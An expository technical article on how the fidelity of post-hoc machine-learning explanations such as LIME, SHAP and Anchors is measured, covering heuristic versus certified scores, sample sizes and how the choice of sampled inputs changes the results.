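# Heuristic and certified measurement of explanation fidelity

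## What explanation quality scores measure

Many machine-learning models are too complicated for a person to see why a particular input led to a particular output. A post-hoc explainer explains the predictions of a trained model without changing it. LIME, SHAP and Anchors are among the best known. Each approximates the model's behaviour around one input with something much simpler, such as a short list of weighted features or an if-then rule. The approximation may match the model on a handful of inputs and differ from it on the next, so researchers have proposed numerical scores for the quality of explanations. The most basic is fidelity, which measures how closely the explanation agrees with the model.

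### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs no access to the model's internals because it only submits inputs and records outputs. Each evaluation of the model on one input is called a query. The method has two phases, perturbing and fitting. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two-phase design in a broad class of explainers.

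Before either phase, LIME translates the input into yes/no features that a person can understand, called the interpretable representation. For a text, each feature records whether a certain word is present, even if the model works with long vectors of numbers. For an image, software first cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels ("superpixels"), and each feature records whether a patch is visible or greyed out. For a row of customer data, a feature can record whether a column keeps its original value. In this representation, the explained input is a row of ones. Converting the features back into raw values can be ambiguous, because many values in a numerical column may count as the same "yes". Shrotri and colleagues pick one of them at random.

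In the perturbing phase, LIME makes altered copies of the input, called perturbations, by switching some of the ones to zeros, which deletes words or greys out patches. It then converts each perturbation back into the model's own format and queries the model on it.

In the fitting phase, the perturbations and the model's answers become training data for a surrogate, the simple model that the explainer offers as a stand-in for the real one. LIME's surrogate is a linear function with at most K non-zero weights, where the user sets K. Write f for the model, g for the surrogate, z for a perturbation in the model's format and z′ for its yes/no version. LIME looks for the g that makes this sum small:

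Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The factor π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the explained input, so mistakes on close copies count for more. The output is a list of features with weights. In one example from the 2016 paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation shows "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. SHAP also fits a linear function to yes/no features, but its weights are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

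Both steps can fail. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which a list of visible and hidden patches cannot explain because the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may also be no short linear function that matches it. They therefore proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed inputs and showing the estimate to the user.

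### Fidelity, true and sampled

Agreement is always agreement on some set of inputs. The neighbourhood is the set of inputs, with a probability distribution over them, on which the surrogate is meant to match the model, and the same surrogate can score well on one neighbourhood and badly on another. For a classifier, fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and model give the same class. Shrotri and colleagues separate two versions of that share. True fidelity, written ρ, covers the whole neighbourhood:

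ρ = (inputs in the neighbourhood on which f and g give the same class) ÷ (all inputs in the neighbourhood)

This form weights every input equally. Under any other distribution, ρ is the probability that f and g agree on an input drawn from it. Sample fidelity, ρ̂, estimates ρ as the share of sampled inputs on which f and g agree.

Suppose a lender's classifier approves or rejects applications using 20 yes/no features, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications. The neighbourhood is all of them, each equally likely, and a simple surrogate gives the same decision as the classifier on 943,718. The surrogate's true fidelity is 943,718 ÷ 1,048,576, or 0.90. An analyst who does not know this draws 100 applications at random, finds agreement on 93 and reports 0.93. A colleague draws another 100, finds agreement on 86 and reports 0.86. Neither made a mistake; their scores for the same surrogate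 differ because they drew different samples.

With 20 features, the analyst could have computed ρ exactly instead of sampling, since checking every application at a thousand queries a second takes about 17 minutes. With 60 features, it would take more than 36 million years, and Shrotri and colleagues point out that real problems can have hundreds of yes/no variables. So in practice, analysts usually have to estimate ρ with ρ̂.

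Many models output a number instead of a class. Fidelity at a single input z can then be 1 − |f(z) − g(z)|, one minus the gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. If the lender's model puts the probability of default at 0.70 and the surrogate puts it at 0.62, fidelity at that application is 0.92. The score is guaranteed to fall between 0 and 1 when both outputs lie in that range, as probabilities do. For house prices in dollars, the formula would need rescaling.

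The class version and the numerical version of fidelity can give opposite results on the same input. With a cut-off at 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 have a numerical fidelity of 0.98 but fall in different classes, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.51 have a numerical fidelity of only 0.52 but fall in the same class. LIME minimises a third quantity, a squared error weighted by closeness. A reported fidelity of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

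### Precision, infidelity and max-sensitivity

When an explanation is a weighted list of words, it is not clear where it stops applying. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who also introduced LIME, show a sentiment model for which the word "not" counts as positive in one sentence but has no such effect in another. A user who applies the explanation for one sentence to the other will guess wrong. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) make the same criticism of linear surrogates in general, because the region where the approximation is accurate is sometimes not stated.

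Anchors replaces the weights with a rule, called an anchor, that specifies which inputs the explanation applies to. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which the model classifies as "positive", the rule is that both "not" and "bad" are present. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction. Its coverage is the probability that a randomly drawn input satisfies the rule. Anchors sets the required precision at 0.95 and selects the anchor with the largest coverage among those that meet it.

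A rule's precision is the fidelity of a surrogate that always gives the explained class, measured only on the part of the neighbourhood where the rule holds. In the invented lending example, a rule that fixes four of the 20 features leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible applications. If the classifier rejects 63,570 of them, the rule "these four values, therefore rejected" has a precision of 0.97. Its coverage is one sixteenth, because it doesn't apply to the other fifteen sixteenths of possible applications.

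Infidelity applies to explanations that assign a weight to each feature, and low values are good. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, start from the idea that the weights ought to predict how much the model's output moves when the input changes. Let I be a random perturbation that somebody subtracts from the input x, and Φ the vector of weights. Then

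infidelity = E[ (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

where E is the average over perturbations. The product I·Φ is the change that the weights predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that occurs. Suppose an explanation gives two yes/no features the weights 0.3 and 0.1. Removing both should lower the output by 0.4. If the output really falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the drop is 0.3, the error is 0.1, and this perturbation contributes 0.01 to the average.

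Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing explanations are each optimal for infidelity under some choice of perturbations. The gradient is optimal when the perturbations are tiny changes to one feature, and Shapley values are optimal (after multiplying the weights by the feature values) under a particular distribution over subsets of features. An infidelity score therefore ranks explanations only relative to a stated distribution of the perturbation I. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach the same view of attribution methods as a family and propose that studies report such choices alongside the weights.

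Max-sensitivity, from the same 2019 paper, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Low max-sensitivity is also good, because very different explanations for two nearly identical applicants are a reason to distrust both explanations. But the formula compares explanations only with each other, not with the model. An explainer that returned the same weights for every input would be worthless, yet its max-sensitivity would be zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues point this out and use the score together with infidelity.

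### Averages and extremes

These scores also differ in how they combine many comparisons into one number.

| Score | What it compares | How the comparisons combine | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of a classifier's surrogate | Class from the surrogate, class from the model | Average over the neighbourhood | High |
| Precision of an anchor | Model's class, explained class | Average over inputs that satisfy the rule | High |
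| Infidelity | Predicted change in output, actual change | Average of squared errors | Low |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanation here, explanation nearby | Largest value | Low |
| Minimum fidelity over a region | Surrogate's output, model's output | Smallest value | High |

The last row comes from Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*. They look for the largest trust region around an input, which is a box where fidelity is at least a threshold θ at every point. Most scores in the literature are averages. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and found that seven take a mean over comparisons and one takes a correlation.

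Average fidelity can be high even when the surrogate is wrong about most of one group. In the lending example, the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on 104,858 applications. With ρ = 0.90, all of these could be among the 131,072 applications that share some three feature values, such as young, self-employed and renting. The surrogate would then be right only 20% of the time within that group, and its overall fidelity would still be 0.90. The minimum agreement over a region would reveal such a failure, but it is a very strict measure. For a classifier, agreement at one input is either 1 or 0, so a single disagreement lowers the minimum for the whole region to 0.

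Sampling also affects average and worst-case scores differently. A sampled average can be higher or lower than the true one. A sampled worst case can make an explanation look better than it is but never worse, because the lowest fidelity in a sample can't be below the true minimum and the largest change found can't exceed the true maximum.

### Heuristic and certified scores

Shrotri and colleagues observe that the accuracy of a fidelity score depends on how many inputs the sampler draws from the neighbourhood and how evenly it draws them, and that earlier work had chosen both the sampler and the sample size heuristically. A score is heuristic if its sampler and sample size come without a stated bound on the score's error. A heuristic score of 0.93 may well be accurate, but the reader cannot tell from the number itself.

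A certified score comes with a certificate, which is a proved bound on the score's distance from the true value under stated assumptions. The tolerance, ε, is the largest error the certificate allows. The certificate is wrong with probability at most δ, the failure probability, and 1 − δ is the confidence. With δ = 0.05, if someone repeats the whole procedure with fresh samples, the error should exceed ε in at most one run in twenty on average.

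A tolerance can be absolute or relative. In the lending example, an absolute tolerance of 0.05 allows any score from 0.85 to 0.95. Shrotri and colleagues use a relative tolerance, which requires the estimate to lie between (1 − ε)ρ and (1 + ε)ρ. With ε = 0.05, the range is 0.855 to 0.945. The two ranges are nearly the same when fidelity is high, but the relative one is much narrower when fidelity is low. For a surrogate with ρ = 0.10, the absolute tolerance allows 0.05 to 0.15, while the relative tolerance allows only 0.095 to 0.105.

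Whether 0.90 is good enough depends on the acceptance threshold θ, the lowest fidelity at which the user will accept an explanation. The user chooses θ; it can't be calculated. Some certificates establish only whether fidelity reaches this threshold. For example, the 2018 definition of an anchor requires the rule's precision to reach the chosen level with probability at least 1 − δ, which certifies a lower limit on the precision but not its exact value.

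### What high fidelity does not show

An explanation can be useless even if a certificate establishes, to any desired accuracy, that ρ is 0.90. If the lender's classifier rejects 943,718 of the 1,048,576 possible applications, a surrogate that rejects everybody has a fidelity of 0.90 but provides no information about any applicant. A perfect copy of the classifier has a fidelity of 1 but is as hard to understand as the original.

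For this reason researchers test usefulness separately. Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish explanations that make sense to a person from explanations that reflect the model accurately, and study only the latter. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat usefulness to people as a separate property, "persuasibility", which can vary between groups of users. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework that covers medical uses, suggests testing usefulness directly by having people do a task with and without the explanation, to see whether it makes them better or faster. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) offers a proof that useful local explanations cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions, even when the provider is honest and the algorithm computes them perfectly. The proof does not rule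 out useful explanations of a model that its users know to be simpler.

High fidelity also does not establish that the explanation describes the model's internal computation, because the score depends only on outputs. If two programs give identical answers by completely different methods, any surrogate will have the same fidelity to both. Yang and colleagues note that a simple proxy usually works differently from the system it imitates. Some authors nevertheless define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's underlying reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does so, and concedes that researchers must then rely on proxies because they cannot observe the decision process directly.

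Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a faithful explanation of an accurate model does not justify a claim about how the phenomenon itself works. For example, a model may forecast rain well from a barometer reading, and an explainer may correctly identify that reading as the decisive feature, even though barometers do not cause rain.

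Finally, an explanation can do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever at least one of two features is present, the input has both, and an explanation names only one. If the other feature is removed, the output stays at 1, so the named feature is enough for the prediction. If the named feature is removed instead, the output also stays at 1, so the prediction doesn't depend on it. The explanation therefore gets the best possible mark on sufficiency, which scores the first test, and the worst on comprehensiveness, which scores the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to an ambiguity in what explanations claim, since naming a feature can mean either that it is enough or that it is needed, and the evaluator has to choose between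 these meanings.

That diagnosis bears on a poor result for infidelity in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024). The researchers trained decision trees, whose decisions can be traced branch by branch, on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images. They derived explanations that they took to be perfect and computed four fidelity metrics on them, including infidelity. Every metric indicated a lack of fidelity, and the best was 30% away from the value it should have had. They concluded that such metrics are not reliable enough for real use. But their explanations weighted each pixel on the tree's path by impurity, a criterion that trees use to choose splits, whereas infidelity tests whether weights predict changes in output. A weight can accurately reflect how the tree chose its splits without predicting how far the output moves when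 a pixel turns black. At least part of the failure may therefore come from a mismatch between the explanations and the metric.

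## How fidelity is usually computed, and why the sample size is fixed in advance

To compute a fidelity score, the evaluator usually picks a sampler, which is a rule for generating random perturbations, and a sample size n. The evaluator then draws n perturbations, queries the model on each, compares each answer with what the explanation implies, and reports the average of the n comparisons. The analyst in the lending example did this with n = 100 and reported 0.93.

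Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, described the procedure for explanations that rank features by importance. They reasoned that small changes to unimportant features should barely change the model's output. They kept the five highest-ranked features fixed, added a little random noise to the others and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the changes to estimate "prediction gap fidelity", which they defined as the average change over all possible noise. Lower values are better.

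The same paper uses only five repetitions for each of two other measures. Instability is how much the explanation changes when every feature gets some noise, and inconsistency is how much it changes when the explainer runs again on the same input. Dai and colleagues don't explain the drop from 1,000 repetitions to five, but the number of queries is a likely reason. One repetition of the fidelity measure takes one query, while one repetition of the instability measure takes a new explanation, and they ran SHAP with a sample size of 1,000. Five repetitions of instability could therefore take about five times as many queries as the entire fidelity score. They also repeated the study on five random splits of the data to test whether explanations were worse for some groups of people, but the spread between splits is not an error bound on any single score.

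### Default sample sizes in software

Explainers need a sample size too, because they fit their surrogates to perturbations. Many users never change the default. The table gives the defaults for LIME, SHAP and several packages that build on or reimplement them: ELI5, which applies LIME to text; R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, a version for R; KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer*, a wrapper that calls LIME; and Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, which covers SHAP in the Alibi library. In the table, M is the number of features.

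| Software | Type of input | Default samples per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Tables | 5,000 |
| LIME | Images | 1,000 |
| R-universe | Tables and text | 5,000 |
| R-universe | Images | 1,000 |
| ELI5 | Text | 5,000 |
| KDD Lab | Tables | 1,000 |
| SHAP (KernelExplainer) | Any | 2M + 2,048 |
| Seldon | Any | 2M + 2,048 |

To explain a row of a table, the KDD Lab wrapper draws a fifth as many samples as LIME itself would, although the method is the same. SHAP's formula gives 2,088 samples for 20 features and 2,168 for 60, while the number of ways to switch the features on and off grows about a trillion-fold. This may be reasonable, since the error of an average depends much more on the number of draws than on the size of the population, but the SHAP documentation gives no error figure to support the default. It says only that more samples lower the variance of the estimates. Seldon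 encourages users to experiment until they find a good balance between accuracy and run time, and the ELI5 documentation says that a larger sample takes more processor time and memory but could give better results.

LIME also returns a quality score, R², with each explanation. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear surrogate reproduces, not the share of inputs on which the two give the same class. The function that computes R² can't query the model, so it reuses the perturbations that LIME used to fit the surrogate. This tends to make the score too high, though only slightly when 5,000 perturbations determine about ten weights. Setting a random seed makes the score repeatable but no more accurate. Without a seed, a second run draws different perturbations and may return a different R².

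At least one package, a Shapley-value package from ModelOriented, instead keeps sampling until its values are sufficiently precise. It also supplies standard errors, but these describe the uncertainty in the feature weights, not how well the explanation agrees with the model.

### Settings in recent research

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) introduced an explainer that scores a feature by how much the model's output varies near the input when that feature is free to change. They compared it with LIME and SHAP on several measures, including faithfulness correlation. To compute this measure, the evaluator repeatedly replaces a random subset of features with neutral or random values and checks whether the size of the change in output correlates with the total weight of the replaced features. They used 100 runs with subsets of six features for faithfulness correlation, and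 10 samples for max-sensitivity and two other measures of robustness.

They used the same settings on every dataset. Their wine data has 11 features, so there are 462 possible subsets of six, while their images of handwritten digits have 64 features and about 75 million such subsets. For a correlation, 100 runs may work about equally well in both cases. Max-sensitivity is more of a concern because it is a maximum, and ten random steps in 64 dimensions can easily miss the direction in which the explanation changes most.

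Gajewski and colleagues took their settings from the original papers and an earlier benchmark, then adjusted them to get what they considered an appropriate distribution of scores. That criterion doesn't address how far each score is from its true value. Two versions of VARSHAP tie for first in their overall ranking, with an average rank of 3.39, and the better of two SHAP variants has an average rank of 3.74. The ranking has no error bars, so a reader can't tell whether new perturbations would reverse the order.

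Cost also limits sample sizes in work on language models. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering express as much confidence in their wording as they have internally. They weren't comparing a surrogate with a model, but their score has the same form as numerical fidelity: one minus the gap between two numbers from 0 to 1.

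One of their three estimates of internal confidence uses resampling. At a given step of the reasoning, the model writes 10 new continuations, and the estimate is the share consistent with the original step. It can therefore take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in tenths. They capped the measure at 20 steps per chain because resampling every step of a long chain would have taken too much computation. Even with the cap, one chain can require 200 continuations of up to 200 tokens (word fragments) each, and most combinations of model, dataset and prompt involved 1,000 chains.

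Unusually, Gani and colleagues tested their cap of 20 steps per chain. They ran the measure with up to 100 steps per chain, repeatedly picked 20 of those steps at random, and found that the dataset averages hardly changed. This is good evidence that 20 steps are enough for dataset averages, but not that they are enough for the score of a single chain. They took the number of continuations, 10, from earlier studies that had found it sufficient. Several of their charts have error bars showing variation between prompts or between runs with different models, but their main table of scores has none.

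### Reasons for a fixed sample

The first reason for sampling is that the number of inputs doubles with each yes/no feature. An evaluator who can only submit inputs and record outputs must query every input to find the exact value of ρ, because the model might agree or disagree with the surrogate on any input left unqueried.

Even with access to the model's internals, fidelity can be hard to compute exactly. Some models can be rewritten as a logical formula, and computing fidelity then means counting the inputs that satisfy it. But this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in a large class of counting problems, and no known algorithm is fast in all cases. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues found exact counting infeasible in practice even for small models, so they used approximate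 counts.

Evaluators also keep samples small because every query takes computing time and often costs money. Gajewski and colleagues needed less than four processor hours to train all their models, but about 1,000 to compute the rankings and another 200 to tune the measures' settings.

Fixing n in advance makes the amount of computation predictable. A bank that wants SHAP explanations for 1,000 applicants with 20 features each can calculate beforehand that the default setting requires about 2.1 million samples. If the procedure instead runs until the result is precise enough, the bank won't know how many samples it needs until the end.

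Using the same n for every explainer also makes benchmarks easier to compare. This is essential for max-sensitivity, because an explainer tested on 10 samples tends to look more stable than the same explainer tested on 1,000. Equal sample sizes do not guarantee equal accuracy, however, because some quantities vary more than others from one perturbation to the next.

The sample size is also fixed in advance for a statistical reason. Suppose the lender's analyst checks the running score after 20 applications and stops if it is at least 0.95. If the true fidelity is 0.90, there is a 39% chance that at least 19 of the 20 agree, and the analyst then reports a score at least 0.05 too high. Fixing n before the first draw prevents the analyst from stopping early because the score is high. Procedures that decide during sampling when to stop need error bounds that account for the repeated checking.

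### The objection to heuristic samples

None of these reasons determines what n should be. In 2022, Shrotri and colleagues made this point about the original LIME and Anchors papers and asked whether scores computed this way can be trusted. They noted that a score from 10 samples will be less accurate than one from 10,000, and argued that such uncertainty can be unacceptable where safety is at stake, as in healthcare. At the time, they knew of no method that could approximate true fidelity well for an arbitrary model without access to its internals.

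They object to choosing the sample size n without regard to the error, not to fixing it in advance. An evaluator can calculate n from an absolute tolerance and a failure probability before drawing any samples, and the resulting score can be certified.

The uneven sampling they complain about is a separate problem, because a larger n reduces the error from chance but not the error from an uneven sampler. Suppose again that the lender's surrogate is wrong only about young, self-employed renters, an eighth of the possible applications. If a sampler draws this group half as often as it should, the scores will settle at 0.95 instead of 0.90, and a million extra draws will not correct them. If it never draws the group, the score will be 1.

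When fidelity is a simple share of agreement, 5,000 independent draws usually keep the chance error below one and a half percentage points, so LIME's default for tables would be enough for many purposes. The objection about the number of samples is stronger against measures that use only five or ten, but the objection about how the samples are drawn applies at any sample size.

### The partial exception of Anchors

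Anchors varies the number of samples it gives each candidate explanation. It looks for a rule with high precision, but computing precision exactly is intractable for an arbitrary model, so Ribeiro and colleagues asked for a probabilistic guarantee instead. Narodytska and colleagues describe the search as a "pure-exploration multi-armed bandit problem". The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and must decide which one to try next. In Anchors, each candidate rule is a machine, and a try means drawing a perturbation that satisfies the rule and querying the model on it. The try succeeds if the model predicts the class being explained. "Pure exploration" means that the only goal is to find the right machine, regardless of successes along the way.

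Suppose three candidate rules are tested on 50 queries each and succeed on 20, 46 and 48. The first rule is almost certainly worse than the others, so more queries on it would be wasted. The other two are too close to separate, so the next queries go to them. The total number of queries therefore depends on how hard the choice turns out to be.

The guarantee for a rule A is

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

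where prec(A) is the rule's precision and τ is the precision that the user requires. A rule's precision is a fixed number, so the probability refers to the random samples: in at most a share δ of searches should the procedure accept a rule that falls short of τ. With δ = 0.05, a company that generates 1,000 explanations should be prepared for as many as 50 such rules on average.

The bound covers much less than a full certificate of fidelity would. It is a lower limit on precision for inputs that satisfy the rule, and it gives no margin of error for the precision that Anchors reports. With τ = 0.95, a rule reported at 0.99 may have a true precision of 0.96 without violating the guarantee. Narodytska and colleagues regard the reported figures as heuristic for this reason. When they checked the figures by approximate counting, they found some fairly accurate and others rather inaccurate.

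Finally, the bound holds only for the distribution from which Anchors draws its perturbations. The lending rule with a precision of 0.97 has 1,966 exceptions among the 65,536 possible applications that satisfy it. If most of the real applicants who satisfy the rule are among those exceptions, its precision for real applicants is below 0.5.

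## Choosing the inputs on which fidelity is measured

The lender's surrogate has a fidelity of 0.90 when all combinations of the 20 features are equally likely. Real applicants aren't distributed this way, and the surrogate's fidelity changes with the distribution.

Take again the case in which all 104,858 disagreements fall among the 131,072 applications from young, self-employed renters, an eighth of the total. Fidelity is 0.20 within that group and 1 everywhere else, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

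ρ = ⅛ × 0.20 + ⅞ × 1 = 0.90

If the errors are spread evenly within the group, fidelity under any other distribution depends only on w, the share of inputs that come from the group:

ρ = 1 − 0.8w

Fidelity is 0.68 for an online lender with 40% of its applicants in the group and 0.99 for a lender with 1%. Drawing more inputs uniformly would only bring the score closer to 0.90 for either lender.

Fidelity also depends on which applicant's decision is being explained. Suppose the sampler keeps each feature with probability 0.9 and flips it otherwise. If the applicant is a young, self-employed renter, about 73% of perturbations (0.9³) stay in the group, and fidelity is 0.42. If the applicant differs on all three features, only one perturbation in a thousand lands in the group, and fidelity is above 0.999.

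### Finding the group that the average hides

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) introduced a measure for this problem, the maximum fidelity gap from average, which is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity of the worst group. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) later used the same measure. In the lending example the gap is 0.70, but the analyst finds it only by checking the right group. Fidelity is 0.80 among all young applicants and 0.60 among the young and self-employed. It falls to 0.20 only when the analyst combines all three features, and 20 yes/no features give 9,120 such three-feature groups.

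Fidelity also differs between groups in real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth by income, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's non-linear behaviour there. R² also falls when a model's outputs vary little within a region, so the surrogate's errors may have grown less than the drop suggests.

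### No surrogate is best everywhere

Explainers already use different neighbourhoods, usually without the user noticing. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight explainers, including LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods, all fit a linear function to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. With 20 features, for example, SHAP puts about 30% of its weight on combinations that switch off exactly one feature or keep exactly one, whereas uniform sampling would produce such a combination about once in 26,000 draws.

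Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Take a class of surrogates, such as linear functions, and find the one whose largest error over the whole input space is smallest. Call that error d. However well a surrogate from the class does on one neighbourhood, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least d. This is because every surrogate in the class has an error of at least d somewhere, and the second neighbourhood only has to include that place. The theorem rules out a single explanation that is best for all neighbourhoods, unless the model is simple enough for the surrogate to copy exactly. It does not show that explanations fail in practice, because the second neighbourhood may be one that nobody cares about.

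### Four ways to draw the inputs

| Method | What it draws | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Every combination of features equally often | Most draws are far from the explained input, and some may be impossible |
| LIME's perturbations | Random combinations, with higher weights for close ones | Few draws are close enough to get much weight |
| Sampling from data | Past cases, or new cases from a distribution fitted to them | Small regions contain few cases |
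| Sampling under logical constraints | Every combination that satisfies the user's rules equally often | Somebody has to write the rules, and common and rare cases count the same |

Uniform sampling is the easiest method to describe and reproduce, but it is hardly local. With 20 features, a typical draw differs from the applicant being explained on ten of them, and only about one draw in 780 differs on three or fewer.

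Uniform sampling also produces impossible inputs. Suppose one of the lender's features records whether the applicant has had a loan before, and another whether the applicant missed a payment on an earlier loan. A quarter of all combinations then describe somebody who missed a payment on a loan they never had. A surrogate with an overall fidelity of 0.90 has a fidelity of 1 on possible applications if all its errors are in that quarter, and 0.87 if none of them are.

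LIME fits its surrogate to inputs close to the one being explained, but an evaluator who counts agreement on LIME's perturbations without applying LIME's weights tests the surrogate mostly on distant ones.

Sampling from data avoids most impossible inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes two ways to do this. DLIME clusters the training data and fits the surrogate only to the cluster containing the input being explained, so the explanation is the same on every run. GMM-LIME fits a mixture of Gaussians to the data and draws new samples from the part of the mixture nearest the input.

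Small regions contain few real cases. If a bank has 50,000 past applications spread evenly over the combinations, a region that fixes ten of the 20 features contains about 49. Shrotri and colleagues raise this objection to methods that fit explanations to the original data, especially when the user wants to set constraints or the data are unbalanced. The surrogate may also overfit the cases used to fit it. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, 2020) gives a bound on how much worse it may do on new cases, but the simplest precaution is to compute fidelity on cases that the explainer has not used.

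### Sampling under logical constraints

Shrotri and colleagues let the user define the neighbourhood with a logical formula over the yes/no features. For an image, the formula might require at least k visible patches, which excludes nearly blank pictures. A sampler then draws combinations of feature values that satisfy the formula. A perfectly uniform sampler gives each of these combinations the same probability, while a faster, almost uniform sampler keeps each probability within a factor of 1 + ε of the uniform value.

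They tested the idea on bank client data, with a model that predicts whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit. They took four integrity constraints from earlier work. Two concern the bank's records. A client counts as never contacted exactly when the time since the last contact is undefined, and exactly when the outcome of the last contact is unknown. The other two say that students are unmarried and under 35, and that clients with an administrative job have a secondary education. Some administrators have degrees, so a sampler that obeys the last rule excludes some real people as well as impossible ones.

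For one client, the explanation without constraints had a fidelity of 0.91 and the explanation with constraints had 0.90, but the two shared only three of their five features. Each score was measured on its own neighbourhood, so similar scores don't show that the explanations are interchangeable.

In the main experiment, Shrotri and colleagues trained 10 random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) with different random seeds. For each forest, they explained 100 inputs to answer why a client whom the bank had never contacted did not subscribe. They computed the fidelity with a method that guarantees its accuracy, and averaged the results. They then repeated the procedure on Adult, a census dataset on which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

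| Data | Neighbourhood | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | No constraints | 0.90 |
| Bank | Integrity constraints | 0.89 |
| Bank | Integrity constraints, and only clients never contacted before | 0.98 |
| Adult | Men without a college degree | 0.68 |
| Adult | Men without a college degree and with no information on capital gains or losses | 0.98 |

Removing the impossible bank clients barely changed the score. Restricting the neighbourhood to clients like those in the question raised the score by nine points and also improved the explanations. Without constraints, the features that appeared most often in the explanations included the number of previous contacts, the time since the last one and its outcome. These are the same for every client who has never been contacted, so they can't distinguish between them. These features never appeared in explanations made with the narrower neighbourhood.

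### Narrowing until the score looks good

The two increases to 0.98 are not equally trustworthy. In the bank experiment, the extra constraint came from the question, which was about clients with no previous contact. In the Adult experiment, the question was about men without a college degree, and the constraint on capital gains and losses was added only after fidelity for that group came out low, at 0.68. The 0.98 applies only to a narrower group, and men with a recorded capital gain still have no good explanation.

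An analyst can always reach a high fidelity score by narrowing the set of inputs far enough. A neighbourhood that contains only the explained input gives a fidelity of 1 to any surrogate that gets that input right. In the lending example, excluding young, self-employed renters also raises fidelity to 1, because they are the only people for whom the surrogate fails. Narrowing may also leave a region where the model gives nearly everybody the same answer, and a surrogate that always gives that answer scores close to 1 there.

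Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose the analyst tries 20 different regions, all with a true fidelity of 0.90, and draws 100 fresh inputs in each. The chance that at least one region scores 0.95 or more is about 70%. Drawing a new sample from the chosen region corrects the inflated score but does not make the region relevant to the question.

A reader can judge a narrowed score much better if the report also gives the score before narrowing, the constraints in the order the analyst added them, and the share of real cases that satisfy them. Shrotri and colleagues mention that, instead of narrowing the neighbourhood, an analyst can change the surrogate, for example from a linear function to a decision tree.

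### LIME's neighbourhood and GLIME

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, examined which images LIME samples. When LIME hides a patch, it fills the space with a reference, such as black or the patch's average colour, so every perturbation is a mixture of original and reference patches. If an image is a point in space with one coordinate per pixel value, the perturbations are the corners of a box, with the original at one corner and the fully hidden image at the opposite one.

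Tan and colleagues found two faults in this neighbourhood. It isn't local, because a typical corner is far from the original. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that distance was about 0.7 times the distance from the original to an all-black image. Blacking out half of the patches should give roughly this ratio, since the square root of one half is 0.71. The neighbourhood is also biased, because all the corners lie on the side of the original that faces the reference. With a white reference instead of a black one, LIME samples a different side and may give a different explanation.

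They tested the bias with six references: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour of the patch. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two references agreed on the most important patch less than 70% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably sampling noise, because LIME's explanations also vary between random seeds. More samples would remove only that noise, because each explanation would still converge to the best fit for its own set of corners, and the sets are different.

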